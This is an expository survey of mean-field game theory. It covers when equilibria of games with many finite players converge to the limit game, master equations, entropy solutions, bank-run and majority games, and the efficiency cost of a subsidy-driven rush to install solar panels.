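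The game need not have an end date if players discount the future. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) proves that a mean-field equilibrium is then an approximate equilibrium for large N, provided the population starts from the equilibrium distribution. Over any fixed stretch of time, a player's average payoff approaches its limit value as N grows. If the stretch is long, payoffs after it carry little weight for any N. For example, at a discount rate of 5% a year, everything after year 100 carries 0.7% of the total weight. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence in N.

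### The equations for N players

Convergence concerns firms that play an exact equilibrium of the finite game instead of the limit strategy. If they commit to their behaviour in advance, one firm's deviation affects its rivals only by moving the share, by at most 1/N. If they watch each other, the rivals also react to the deviation and then to each other's reactions. A proof has to show that the combined effect of these reactions stays small.

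The late-arrival game shows what the firms have to solve. Suppose each firm has N rivals, of whom n are in G, and let v_n(t) be its expected remaining cost if it is still in D. Then

−dv_n/dt = n/N − v_n²/(4σ²) + (N − n)·(v_n/(2σ²))·(v_{n+1} − v_n), with v_n(T) = 0.

The first two terms are the same as in the mean-field equation, with n/N in place of p. The last term covers the rivals' moves. N − n rivals are still in D, and each sees the same count as our firm and so switches at the same rate, v_n/(2σ²). Each switch changes our firm's expected cost from v_n to v_{n+1}.

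All these values are known at the closing date, so a computer can solve the whole system backward from there, without having to match a forward equation. Gomes and colleagues use this to prove that their two-state game with finitely many players has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, whether players are drawn to the crowd or avoid it. Unlike in the limit, their proof doesn't need the monotonicity condition.

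The finite game can be very close to the limit even with few players. In a one-year game with σ = 1, a firm with two rivals, one of which has installed, has an expected cost of 0.516. In the mean-field game that starts with half the population in G, the expected cost is 0.518. With 100 rivals, 50 of which have installed, the gap is about 0.00006.

### A proof for short games

Gomes and colleagues were the first to prove convergence for games of this kind, by comparing the finite game with the limit directly. They track the error in the share, which builds up from the start of the game, and the error in the values, which builds up backward from the closing date. Errors in the values cause errors in the switching rates and so in the share, which in turn cause further errors in the values.

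Their estimates show that the combined mean-square error is at most TC times itself plus C/N, where C depends on the costs. If TC is below 1, it follows that the error is at most

C/((1 − TC)·N).

The typical error is the square root of this, so it falls like 1/√N. The factor 1/(1 − TC) is 2 when TC is 0.5 and 10 when TC is 0.9. When TC is 1 or more, the argument gives no bound.

The proof also needs every difference v_{n+1} − v_n to be of order 1/N, so that no single rival matters much. Gomes and colleagues prove this only for short games. The other players' reactions make the equations for these differences quadratic, so an upper bound on the differences can grow without limit in a finite time.

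### The master equation

A proof for longer games starts from the limit of the N-player equations themselves. As N grows, n/N becomes the share p, and v_n(t) becomes a smooth function U(t, p). In the last term, the number of rivals still in D is N(1 − p), while the effect of one more switch is about ∂U/∂p divided by N. The two factors of N cancel, which leaves

−∂U/∂t = p − U²/(4σ²) + (1 − p)·(U/(2σ²))·∂U/∂p, with U(T, p) = 0.

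This is the master equation for the late-arrival game. It gives the expected cost of being in D at every time and for every share, including shares the population never reaches in equilibrium.

The two mean-field equations follow from the master equation. If the share starts at some value and rises at the rate (1 − p)·U/(2σ²), the last term of the master equation is exactly the change in U caused by the share's movement, so v(t) = U(t, p(t)) satisfies the backward equation from the earlier section. The master equation therefore gives U for all starting shares together, while shooting gives it for one at a time. With more than two states, U also depends on the player's own state, and the share becomes a list of the fractions of players in each state.

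*Analysis of a Finite State Many Player Game Using its Master Equation* (Bayraktar and Cohen, 2018) and *Convergence, Fluctuations and Large Deviations for finite state Mean Field Games* (Cecchin and Pelino, 2017) independently use the master equation to prove convergence for any number of states. Both adapt a method that Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions developed for players whose states vary continuously.

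The proof begins by substituting U into the N-player equations, which it almost satisfies. The only mismatch is that those equations contain the difference U(t, p + 1/N) − U(t, p), while the master equation contains the slope of U in p. If this slope does not change too abruptly, the difference equals the slope divided by N, with an error of order 1/N². Each player has at most N rivals, so these errors add up to a total mismatch of order 1/N.

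A small error in an equation can still produce a large error in its solution, and the rest of the proof rules this out. Bayraktar and Cohen track the squared gap between the exact value and U while the players follow their exact equilibrium. Part of the change in this squared gap comes from players' own moves between states. If players move often enough, this part is large enough to offset the errors in their switching rates. The squared gap then grows at most exponentially from a source of order 1/N², so the gap itself is of order 1/N. Averaged over the players, the exact value differs from U by at most C/N, however long the game.

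This argument avoids the short-game restriction because it needs a bound on the slope of only one function, U. Gomes and colleagues needed a bound on the differences v_{n+1} − v_n that held for every N at once. The 1/N and 1/√N rates are compatible because they apply to different gaps. The 1/N result compares the finite game with U at the actual share, while Gomes and colleagues compare it with the value on the predicted path, and the actual share differs from that path by about 1/√N.

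### What convergence requires

Besides a smooth U, the proofs require each player to have a single best switching rate that varies continuously with the values. Every switching rate must also stay above some positive minimum, so that a player always has some chance of moving from any state to any other. This condition holds if the game sets a minimum rate, or if the cost of a rate rises without limit as the rate approaches zero. Bayraktar and Cohen compare it to requiring enough noise in models where states vary continuously.

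The solar model does not meet the last requirement, because a firm in G never leaves and a firm in D can choose a rate of zero. Strictly, only the short-game theorem covers it. Adding a small involuntary switching rate in both directions would bring the model closer to the conditions of the newer theorems, but those theorems also require a smooth U.

The monotonicity condition matters here only because it helps guarantee that smoothness. Cecchin and Pelino prove that if the condition holds and the costs are smooth enough, the master equation has exactly one smooth solution for a game of any length. Without the condition, a smooth solution generally exists only for short games.

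The late-arrival game shows how smoothness can fail. When few firms have adopted, the cosine solution from the earlier section gives the slope of U at the start of the game:

∂U/∂p = σ√2·tan(ωT) at p = 0, where ω = 1/(σ√2).

With σ = 1, the slope is 1.2 for a one-year game, 9.0 for a two-year game and 93 for a game of 2.2 years. It becomes infinite at T* = πσ/√2, about 2.22 years. In longer games, a rush can start from an empty G, so the smooth solution breaks down at the same game length where the limit game gains another equilibrium.

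### What happens to the population

Because convergence of values does not by itself show how the players behave, Cecchin and Pelino pair each player in the exact N-player equilibrium with an imaginary player who draws the same random numbers but follows the mean-field strategy. They prove that the expected largest distance between the two during the game is at most C·N^(−1/9), and that the same bound applies to the distance between the actual and predicted distributions of players.

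Mathematicians call this kind of result propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. The players start out independent, and for large N they stay nearly independent even though each reacts to all the others, so the averaging from the first section still applies.

A rate of N^(−1/9) is very slow, since halving the bound takes 512 times as many players. It comes from a general estimate for whole paths, and Cecchin and Pelino note that the rate improves to 1/√N if one looks at each date separately. Bayraktar and Cohen show that √N times the gap between the actual and predicted distributions approaches a random process described by a stochastic differential equation, so the typical error along the path is of order 1/√N.

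The paper replaces the exact equilibrium with a simpler population in which each player applies U to the actual share. This works because the two populations differ by only about 1/N, much less than the random fluctuations of about 1/√N.

Large departures from the predicted path are much rarer. Cecchin and Pelino prove that the probability of such departures falls exponentially with N. For example, if firms install independently, each with probability one half, the chance that at least 60% of them install is about 3% with 100 firms and less than one in a billion with 1,000.

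These results all assume that random shocks are independent across players and that costs depend only on other players' states. Costs can also depend on what others are currently doing. For example, an installer might raise prices when many firms order at once, regardless of how many have already installed. *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control* (2026) proves a rate of convergence for a class of such games with continuously varying states.

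### Games that never end

The constants in the finite-horizon proofs grow with the length of the game, so those proofs do not extend directly to a game that goes on forever. Cohen and Zell (2024), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibria of Finite-State Ergodic Markovian Mean Field Games*, study players who minimise their average cost per unit of time over an infinite future. They again assume that all switching rates stay above a positive minimum. This makes the influence of a player's starting state fade exponentially, so early errors die out instead of building up. Cohen and Zell use this to prove, without the monotonicity condition, that any solution of the mean-field equations gives a C/√N-Nash equilibrium.

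The master equation provides another strategy, in which a player puts the actual share into U instead of the predicted one and so reacts when the population strays from its expected path. Cohen and Zell prove that this strategy also forms a C/√N-Nash equilibrium, but here they do need monotonicity. A deviating player changes the share, the others respond, and their responses change the share again. Aversion to crowds keeps this feedback from growing, which is necessary in an endless game.

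They also compare the strategies in a numerical example, solving the mean-field equations directly and approximating the master equation with a neural network. When players reacted to the actual share, the population stayed closer to the equilibrium distribution and reached extreme distributions less often, and the players had lower costs. The proved rate is C/√N for both strategies, so it doesn't show which one works better in a finite population.

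A simple calculation suggests why reacting helps. Suppose 100 players move back and forth between two equally good states at a rate of 1. The share in one state then typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points. Now suppose players leave the crowded state faster and the less crowded one more slowly, with rates of 1.1 and 0.9 when the split is 55 to 45. The typical difference falls to about 3.5 points, and the players spend less time in crowds. But they have to observe the actual share, whereas the mean-field strategy requires them to know only the time and their own state.

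It is still an open question whether exact equilibria converge in these infinite-horizon games when players react to the current state of the population. Cohen and Zell cite a related model with continuously varying states as a reason for caution. In that model, Cardaliaguet and Rainer found several possible limits even though the mean-field game had only one equilibrium.

### Discrete time

*Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* proves that when players move only at fixed dates, a finite-player game has a symmetric equilibrium under mild conditions but may have several. The equilibrium is unique if the time step is short enough, even without the monotonicity condition.

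A game with two firms and one step of length h illustrates the reason. A firm still in D at the end loses 4 if its rival has switched and nothing otherwise. Switching with probability a costs a²/(2h), so a certain switch costs 1 when h is 0.5 and 5 when h is 0.1. If the rival switches with probability b, the best reply is a = 4hb, up to a maximum of 1. For any h, it is an equilibrium for neither firm to switch. If h is above 0.25, it is also an equilibrium for both to switch for certain. If h is below 0.25, each firm's best reply to any positive probability is a smaller one, so the only equilibrium is for neither to switch. The short step creates inertia because it makes a sudden move too costly.

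The required time step can depend on the number of players, N, and the length of the game, but for short games the same threshold works for every N. When the step is below this threshold, the finite-player game and the mean-field game each have a unique equilibrium. The finite-player values and strategies converge to the mean-field ones as N grows, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence. If N is fixed and the step shrinks to zero, the discrete-time equilibrium converges to the continuous-time one for games of any length.

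## Where the finite game and the limit give different answers

The convergence proofs do not cover late-arrival games longer than T* = πσ/√2, where a rush becomes possible. When such a game starts with G empty, the finite game and its limit can give completely different answers.

### Firms that watch each other never start the rush

Suppose none of N firms has installed panels. As in Flandoli and colleagues' cost, the adopter share is the number of installations divided by N. Let u_n(t) be the expected remaining cost of a firm in D when n of its rivals are in G. If the firms watch each other, the N-player equation for n = 0 is

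−du_0/dt = (N − 1)·(u_0/(2σ²))·(u_1 − u_0) − u_0²/(4σ²), with u_0(T) = 0.

The equation for u_0 has no running cost term, because the share is zero. Every term on the right-hand side contains u_0, so u_0 = 0 is a solution, and by the standard theory of differential equations it is the only one. A firm's best installation rate is u_0/(2σ²), which is therefore zero, so no firm ever installs, however many firms there are and however long the game lasts.

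The two-firm case shows why fear of a rush cannot sustain itself. Let σ be 1 and the game last four years, and let m be the highest value that u_0 reaches in the last year. A rival then tries to install at a rate of at most m/2, so its chance of installing during that year is at most m/2. If it does, the other firm loses at a rate of ½ per year for at most a year. A firm that makes no effort therefore expects to lose at most m/4. Hence m ≤ m/4, so m is zero and neither firm makes any effort in the last year. Now let m be the highest value of u_0 in the half-year before that. The rival's chance of installing in that half-year is at most m/4 and the loss is at most 2, so m ≤ m/2 and m is again zero. Repeating this step back to the start of the game shows that neither firm ever makes any effort.

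The steps have to be shorter when there are more firms, because more rivals could move first. For 100 firms and four years, each step must last less than two days. In the limit no step is short enough, so the rush can still happen.

### Firms that commit can rush

Now suppose each firm fixes its switching rate in advance as a function of time. If each rival has installed by time t with probability p(t), a firm in D expects to pay (N − 1)p(t)/N, since it never counts itself among the adopters. This is the late-arrival cost κp from earlier, with κ = (N − 1)/N. A rush is therefore an equilibrium when

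T > (πσ/√2)·√(N/(N − 1)).

The table shows the results for σ = 1.

| Number of firms | Shortest game that allows a rush (years) | Chance that a firm installs in a 2.74-year rush |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | no rush |
| 4 | 2.57 | 19% |
| 10 | 2.34 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.23 | 49% |
| Limit | 2.22 | 50% |

The rush in the limit game is a good approximation when firms commit, but not when they watch each other. The companies in Flandoli and colleagues' model plan at the outset, which is closer to commitment. The disagreement also matters less for Italy, because some companies already had panels in 2011, and the limit game has only one equilibrium in that case.

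### How a near-equilibrium can be far from an equilibrium

By Cecchin and Fischer's theorem, the rush strategy is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the finite game, even when firms watch each other. So with 1,000 firms and a 2.74-year game, an outcome in which half of them install is close to an equilibrium. But in the only exact equilibrium for firms that watch each other, no firm installs.

The two sets of strategies differ mainly in what a firm does while nobody has installed. In the rush, each firm initially tries to install at a rate of 0.354 a year, so the first of 1,000 firms installs after about a day on average. A firm's effort during that day costs less than 0.0004, out of an expected total of about 0.71, so a mistake confined to that day barely affects its payoff.

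After the first installation, even an accidental one, firms that watch each other should rush too. One adopter among 1,000 is a starting share of 0.1%, which grows to 50.2% by the closing date in the limit game. The exact equilibrium therefore depends on the period before the first installation, which lasts a day if firms rush and forever if they don't.

Nutz and colleagues warn that in general there may be no exact equilibrium near an approximate one, so a small epsilon is a poor measure of how far the population is from an exact equilibrium.

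### A game in which the majority stays ahead

*On the convergence problem in mean field games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) works out in full a case with several equilibria. Players can move between two states, A and B. Moving at rate a costs a²/2 per unit of time, and this is the only cost before the closing date. Let m be the share of players in A minus the share in B. At the closing date a player in A receives m and a player in B receives −m, so everyone wants to finish in the majority.

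The limit game has three equilibria if it lasts long enough. The critical length is 0.5 for an even start, about 1.02 if 60% of players start in A, about 1.57 if 80% do, and 2 if all of them do. In an equilibrium, the final value M of m satisfies

T²M³ + T(2 − T)M|M| + (1 − 2T)M = m₀,

where m₀ is the starting value. When T = 2 the middle term disappears and the equation becomes 4M³ − 3M = m₀. With 60% in A at the start, m₀ is 0.2 and the solutions are 0.898, −0.067 and −0.831. State A therefore ends with 95%, 47% or 8% of the players. The same population, with the same costs, can increase its majority, narrowly lose it or abandon it almost entirely.

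A game with finitely many players who watch each other has only one equilibrium. Cecchin and colleagues prove that in this equilibrium a player in the same state as most of the others makes no effort to leave. Only players in the minority move, so the majority can never become a minority. As the number of players grows, the population's path converges to the limit equilibrium in which A goes from 60% to 95%.

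The other two equilibria rely on players following a timetable. If everyone knows that A will shrink to 8%, a player does better to leave A while it still has the majority. Players who respond to the actual count have no such timetable. At the closing date, being in the majority is better at every possible count, so by backward induction a player never gains by leaving it.

When the population does not start evenly split, values in the finite game and the limit differ by at most C/N, and players' paths in the two differ by at most C/√N in expectation. In both cases, C grows without bound as the start approaches an even split.

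At an exactly even start, the limit game also has an equilibrium in which nobody moves. Cecchin and colleagues' simulations suggest that a large finite population instead ends up with a majority in A about half the time and in B the other half, although they do not prove this. In an evenly split population of 100, for example, each player has 50 rivals in the other state and only 49 in its own. Everyone is therefore in a minority among the others and tries to move, and the first to succeed creates a majority.

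The late-arrival game gives the opposite result. When firms watch one another, the finite game keeps the "nobody switches" outcome and discards the rush. One player's move can tip an even split, which lies in the middle of the possible shares. An empty G is at the edge of that range, with every firm in D. No firm then has a reason to leave, so no one makes a move that could tip the outcome.

### Entropy solutions

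The master equation gives another description of the equilibrium that survives. In Cecchin and colleagues' game, only the difference Z between the cost of being in B and the cost of being in A matters. If s is the time left, the master equation becomes

∂Z/∂s + ∂/∂m [ m·Z|Z|/2 − Z²/2 ] = 0, with Z = 2m when s = 0.

This equation is a conservation law. Similar equations describe traffic, where a gradual change in the density of cars can steepen into the abrupt tail of a jam. Here, near an even split, the slope of Z in m is 2/(1 − 2s), where s is the time left. The slope is 2 at the closing date, 4 at s = 0.25, and infinite at s = 0.5. For larger s, no smooth solution exists.

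Many solutions with a jump still exist. Mathematicians choose the one in which the paths that carry information run into the jump and never out of it, and call it the entropy solution. *Remarks on potential mean field games* (2024) traces the name to the principle that physical entropy must increase with time. In this game the paths are the population's equilibrium paths, traced backward from the closing date. The condition means that, on either side of an even split, the larger state is the better one to be in. With two units of time left, Z jumps from −0.634 to 0.634 as A's share passes one half.

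Cecchin and colleagues prove that the finite game's values converge to this solution. Their proof relies on the fact that players never cross the jump, since a majority never becomes a minority. Because it doesn't use the entropy condition itself, the method may be useful in games whose master equation is harder to analyse.

The surviving equilibrium also minimises the players' total effort cost minus M²/2. For T = 2 and a 60% start, this quantity is −0.238 for the equilibrium that ends at 95%, −0.111 for the one that ends at 8% and 0.006 for the one that ends at 47%. A game with such a quantity is called a potential game, and each equilibrium is a candidate for the minimum. The quantity differs from the players' combined net cost because they receive M² at the closing date, not M²/2.

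Cecchin and Delarue (2020), in *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games*, extend the idea to potential games with any finite number of states. They add a random shock that affects all players together, which makes the equilibrium unique. Letting the shock shrink to zero then rules out equilibria that do not minimise the total.

The late-arrival game is also a potential game. Its potential adds up effort costs and subtracts half the square of the adopter share at each moment. This potential is zero if nobody switches and about −0.026 for the rush to 50%, so the criterion favours the rush. However, firms that watch each other do not switch when they start with no adopters. Shared shocks and individual randomness can therefore select different equilibria.

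A finite population does not generally settle on the equilibrium with the lowest cost for its members. Cecchin and colleagues cite a game with continuously varying states, studied by Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, in which letting the population grow and letting shared shocks vanish both lead to the same pair of equilibria, but a different equilibrium minimises the typical player's cost.

For more general games, the link between finite populations and entropy solutions is still unproved. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium for a certain class of mean field games* (2025) uses entropy solutions to choose among equilibria in a simple class of games. Its rule works for almost every starting distribution made up of finitely many points, and small random shocks lead to the same choice. The paper leaves open whether the N-player equilibria converge to the entropy solution.

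### Many equilibria and involuntary moves

In the game just described, the limit has at most three equilibria, but in Bayraktar and Zhang's follow-the-crowd game the number of equilibria grows with the length of the game. They prove that when players never move involuntarily, the finite game still converges to only one of these, the equilibrium given by the entropy solution. As before, players in the majority stay where they are, so a population that starts with 60% in one state keeps its majority there.

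Bayraktar and Zhang's proof fails if players also move involuntarily at a rate between 0 and ½. Random moves can then carry the population across an even split, where the value jumps, and the argument no longer controls the error. They leave this case open.

Even at these rates, the limit game can have a single equilibrium if the population starts far from an even split. When the involuntary rate is 0.25, the equilibrium is unique for any game length if at least 79% of players start in the same state.

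### Counting who follows each departure

When players choose a date instead of a rate, the finite game can itself have several equilibria. This happens in Nutz and colleagues' bank-run game, where a client leaves once its private signal plus cρ reaches the interest rate r. Some equilibria of the limit game are not close to any equilibrium of the finite game.

In the limit, an equilibrium share ρ at a given date must equal the fraction of clients whose private signal is at least r − cρ. If a few more clients leave, this threshold falls, and some of the remaining clients now have signals above it. Let α be the average number of further clients that one extra departure pushes over the threshold. It equals c times the density of signals at the threshold.

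Nutz and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is a limit of finite-population equilibria if α is below 1. It is not a limit if α is above 1 over some interval of dates, and it may or may not be one if α is exactly 1. The threshold resembles that of an epidemic, which dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case.

For example, let r and c both be 1, and let the signals lie between 0 and 1 with a tent-shaped density that peaks at ½. The limit has equilibria in which nobody leaves, half leave and everyone leaves. α is 0 at the two extreme equilibria, because the density is zero at the ends, and 2 at the middle one. Nutz and colleagues simulated the game with 10,000 clients and found an equilibrium near one half in only about 12.5% of the draws.

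Their theory explains this number. In a finite population, an equilibrium needs a gap between the last client who leaves and the first who stays, wide enough that one departure does not push the next client over. On average α signals lie in a band of that width, and the chance that none does is e^(−α). The expected number of finite equilibria near the limit one is

e^(−α)/|α − 1|,

which is 0.135 for α = 2. The chance of finding at least one cannot exceed that. The result doesn't depend on the assumption that clients ignore their own effect on the bank. Even with a looser definition of equilibrium that drops the requirement of a gap, about 41% of large populations have none near one half.

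The case α = 1 matters because finite equilibria may not converge to every equilibrium of the limit. Suppose each client has a signal of ½ or 2 with equal probability, and r and c are again 1. Clients with the high signal leave at once. If they are fewer than half, the others estimate a rate below 1 and stay. If they are half or more, everyone leaves. With many clients, each outcome has a probability of about one half. The limit also has an equilibrium in which half leave, but no sequence of finite equilibria converges to it. It is only a limit of approximate equilibria, in which clients with the low signal stay even when leaving would be slightly better.

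Cases like this are rare, because an arbitrarily small change to all the signals can remove them. If the limit game has only one equilibrium, every sequence of finite-game equilibria converges to it. An equilibrium with α above 1 can reappear in a random limit, where the population ends near it with some probability and near another equilibrium otherwise.

### When players see the crowd imperfectly

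So far, players who watch have seen the exact count. *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) shows that much depends on this. In its model, each member of a population leaves at a rate of 1, and a newcomer replaces it. The newcomer chooses an action once, keeps it until it leaves, and discounts future payoffs at rate r.

When players observe the population exactly, a large finite population can sustain behaviour that is impossible in the limit. Suppose contributing to a public good costs c, and everyone receives x, the fraction of members who contribute. In the limit no newcomer contributes, since one person's choice does not change x. In a finite population, newcomers can follow the rule "contribute only if every current member contributes". A newcomer who does not contribute saves c, but all later newcomers stop contributing too, and x decays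 like e^(−t) as members leave. The newcomer's average loss from this decay is 1/(2 + r), or about 0.49 when r is 0.05. If c is less than that, the rule is an equilibrium for every sufficiently large population.

Iijima and Oyama remove this kind of equilibrium by giving newcomers a noisy signal of the crowd, such as the actions of a random sample of members. The distribution of signals must change gradually with the crowd. Newcomers then can't reliably tell whether 100% or 99.9% of the crowd took an action, so they can't react sharply to one person. Iijima and Oyama prove that in a large enough population, every equilibrium choice is nearly optimal for someone who believes they have no effect on others. The same error bound applies to all equilibria, which matters because the number of equilibria can grow with the population.

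Noise also helps select an equilibrium when actions are strategic complements. Suppose action 1 gives a payoff of x, the share of members using it, and action 0 always gives 0.6. In the limit with exact observation, the game among patient newcomers has several equilibria, including some in which they choose action 1 if enough members use it. With a little noise, the only equilibrium is for all newcomers to choose action 0, even if every member currently uses action 1.

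To see why, suppose newcomers choose action 1 when their signal is above some threshold z. A newcomer whose signal is exactly z doesn't know whether the share is just above the tipping point, and about to rise to 1, or just below it, and about to fall to 0. Iijima and Oyama show that the newcomer should assign these outcomes probabilities of about 1 − z and z. If the share rises, it is equally likely to be anywhere between z and 1 when the newcomer leaves, and if it falls, anywhere between 0 and z. So every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever z is. Action 1 is then worth ½ on average, which is less than 0.6, so the newcomer strictly prefers action 0 and the threshold cannot be an equilibrium.

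In general, newcomers choose the action that is better on average when all shares are equally likely. In games between two players with two actions, this is the risk-dominant action, the safer choice for someone who has no idea what the other will do. The result requires patient players, small noise and a population that is large for that level of noise. If the population stays fixed while the noise shrinks to zero, the game returns to exact observation and can have many equilibria.

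This shows that the assumption that "firms can see each other" is too vague to predict whether a rush occurs. It doesn't settle what happens in the late-arrival game, where firms choose how much effort to make and a closing date ends the game.

### What to check before relying on the limit

Someone using a mean-field equilibrium to predict a finite population should first find all the equilibria of the limit. In a two-state game, scanning the possible starting values in the shooting method finds them. If there is only one equilibrium and each player always has a single best rate that varies smoothly, the convergence theorems usually apply. Uniqueness alone is not enough. Cecchin and colleagues cite examples with finite action sets in which the limit has one equilibrium but the finite game has several, and some sequences of these do not converge to the limit.

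When the limit has several equilibria, it helps to shift the starting share by 1/N and solve again. If the result changes a lot, as it does when a single firm adopts in the late-arrival game, the prediction depends on details that the limit leaves out, such as whether a firm might install by accident.

Keeping only the equilibria to which the loop of guesses and responses converges can mislead. In Cecchin and colleagues' game with T = 2 and a 60% start, a small error in the expected final value of m shrinks to about a quarter of its size in each round near the equilibrium that ends at 8%. The loop can therefore settle there, although players who watch each other never follow that path. In the late-arrival game, errors around the "nobody switches" equilibrium grow when T is above T*, yet firms that watch each other stay there. Nutz and colleagues' test was made for their stopping game and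 doesn't automatically apply to other games.

Anyone using the limit needs to know what players can observe and how quickly they can react. When players see exactly how many others are in each state, the most direct way to check the limit is to solve the finite game. With two states and identical players, a game with 1,000 firms gives about 1,000 equations, which a computer can solve backward from the closing date. Comparing the two solutions for several starting shares, including those next to any jump, shows whether they agree for that population.

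## What the rush costs compared with coordinated switching

In equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own strategy, but all of them might do better if they coordinated. Theorists measure the loss from not coordinating by comparing the equilibrium with the single strategy a hypothetical social planner would choose for the whole population to minimize average cost.

### The planner's problem and the price of anarchy

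The planner and the firms face the same costs, but only the planner accounts for how a change of strategy affects the path p(t). Each firm is too small to affect p(t), so it treats the path as fixed when comparing two strategies. When the planner compares them, all the firms change strategy together, so p(t) changes too. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, give the conditions for both problems in a model where players move continuously and incur a cost for speed. The planner's conditions have one extra term, the effect of a player's position on everyone else's costs.

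Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, measure this neglect with the price of anarchy, a ratio taken from the study of selfish drivers choosing routes. It is the average cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the planner's average cost. It is never below 1, because the planner could always copy the equilibrium.

They calculate the ratio for games in which players' states respond linearly to everyone's states and actions, and costs are quadratic. The ratio is exactly 1 if, for example, each player's cost is the square of its distance from the population's average. A player who moves shifts the average slightly, which raises costs a little for players on one side and lowers them for players on the other. These effects cancel, so ignoring them does not raise the total cost. If each player's cost is instead the square of its distance from half the average,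 the effects no longer cancel, and the ratio is above 1 unless the average is zero.

The ratio of the equilibrium cost to the planner's cost tends to 1 as the cost of effort becomes very large, because players then move little under either arrangement. The ratio grows without limit as the population's average pulls harder on each player's state. When the pull is strong, selfish players correct a displacement only about half as strongly as the planner would make them. The planner's cost then grows in proportion to the pull, while the equilibrium cost grows at least as fast as the square of the pull.

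*Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (2017) cites a game of charging electric vehicles whose equilibrium becomes socially optimal as the number of vehicles grows, if the game is a potential game. Not all potential games are efficient, however. The late-arrival game is a potential game, and its rush is wasteful.

### The race against a rising price

In the invented game, the benefit of switching at time t is 10 − (t − 5)², and the price is 4 times the share of firms that have already switched. The order of switching determines which firm pays which price, but the average price is always 2. A planner can therefore raise average earnings only by raising the benefit, which peaks at t = 5. If every firm switches then, they earn 8 on average, compared with 6 in equilibrium.

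If the price is c times the share, the planner achieves 10 − c/2 and the equilibrium 10 − c, so the loss is c/2. The loss does not depend on how sharply the benefit peaks. For example, with a benefit of 10 − (t − 5)²/4, firms would start switching at t = 1 instead of t = 3 but would still lose 2. The loss is smaller when there are fewer firms. With N firms it is 2 − 2/N, which is 1 for two firms and 1.5 for four.

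The price of anarchy is less informative here because it depends on what counts as a cost. If the cost is the shortfall from the 10 that a lone firm would earn, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If we compare payoffs instead, it is 8/6, or about 1.33.

The planner's timing cannot hold without help, since a firm that switches just before the others pays nothing and earns almost 10. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues call the most that a single player can gain by leaving the planner's plan the price of instability. Here it is 2, and a fee of 2 on switching before t = 5 removes the temptation. With everyone else waiting until t = 5, a firm that goes at an earlier time t earns

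10 − (5 − t)² − 2 = 8 − (5 − t)²,

which is less than the 8 it expects from waiting. Nobody ever pays the fee.

The fee also rules out any other equilibrium. If a share q of firms switched early, the last of them would pay a price of 4q plus the fee and earn less than 8 − 4q. By waiting until t = 5, it would join the remaining firms, which pay 4q + 2(1 − q) on average and earn 8 − 2q.

Halving the fee to 1 still removes three quarters of the waste. Half the firms then switch early, starting at t = 3.59, and the other half wait until t = 5. The average loss falls from 2 to 0.5 if the government returns the revenue to the firms.

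A ban on switching before t = 5 would have the same effect as the full fee. A shorter ban makes the game open late, so a ban until t = 4.5 would give firms 7.75, close to the planner's 8, but a ban that ended before t = 3.59 would achieve nothing.

The textbook remedy is to charge each firm for the harm it does to others. A firm that switches when the share is p raises the price by the same small amount for each of the 1 − p firms behind it, so the charge is 4(1 − p). Price and charge add up to 4 at every share, so no firm has a reason to go early, and everyone switches at t = 5. But each firm earns only 6, as in the race, unless the government returns the 2 per firm that it collects. In the model of Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, one change to players' costs makes them behave as the planner would want, and a different change gives them the planner's average cost.

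### A rush with nothing to gain

If nobody has switched at the start of the late-arrival game, the planner does nothing and every firm's cost is zero. In a game of 2.74 years with σ = 1, half the firms move into G during the rush, and the average cost per firm is 0.71. About 0.16 of this is effort, and the other 0.55 is the late-arrival cost, which exists only because of the rush.

The planner's cost is zero, so the price of anarchy is infinite however small the rush. The ratio becomes useful when some firms have already switched. With 10% in G at the start and two years to run, a firm in D pays 0.2 if no other firm switches. The planner cannot improve on that, because late-arrival costs across the population are p(1 − p) per year, which rises until half the firms have switched and returns to its starting level only at 90%. Reaching 90% within two years would take effort worth at least 0.8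 per firm. In equilibrium a firm in D expects to pay 0.43, so the price of anarchy is a little over 2.

The two games need different remedies. In the price game, a firm gains by deviating from the planner's plan even if it trusts the others to follow it. In the late-arrival game with an empty G, "nobody switches" is an equilibrium, and the price of instability is zero. A charge of 1 per year on every firm in G would rule out the rush, because the late-arrival cost can never exceed 1, but it would also tax firms for owning solar panels.

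### When a government may want the rush

The calculation above counts only the firms' own costs, but solar power also benefits people outside the game by replacing fossil fuels. Few governments would therefore tax solar panels to keep firms from installing them too fast.

Suppose each firm in G provides the public with a benefit of b per year. A firm that switches saves p per year but raises the costs of the firms still in D by 1 − p in total. It ignores both that harm and the public benefit. If b is above 1 − p, the firm has too little reason to switch, and the right correction is a subsidy instead of a fee.

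In the 2.74-year rush, firms spend an average of 0.92 years in G before the closing date. The rush is therefore better than doing nothing if 0.92b exceeds 0.71, which means b must be above 0.77. That threshold is high, but panels outlast the subsidy scheme, and Italy's tariff contracts ran for 20 years. If the benefit continues for 20 years after the closing date, the threshold falls to about 0.065.

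The late-arrival cost may also overstate the waste. When a subsidy fund runs low, the money one firm misses has usually gone to another, but the model includes only the loss. If the entire late-arrival cost is a transfer of this kind, the rush wastes only the 0.16 of effort.

Installing panels in a rush has a higher effort cost than necessary because firms hurry at the start and slow down towards the end. A planner who wanted half of them to install by the closing date could spread the work more evenly and reduce the effort cost from 0.16 to 0.125. A government might still prefer a rush because it can start one with a limited fund and a deadline, without directing anybody.

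Flandoli and colleagues draw this conclusion from Italy's 2011 subsidy. They recommend a similar scheme for households, whose installations have stagnated. Households did not respond to the 2011 scheme as companies did, and the researchers attribute this to weaker planning and preparation. A new scheme would therefore need a clear starting date known in advance, and they suggest advertising it and instructing the administrators of apartment buildings. Their model does not include any public benefit, so the recommendation depends on solar power having value that the model leaves out.

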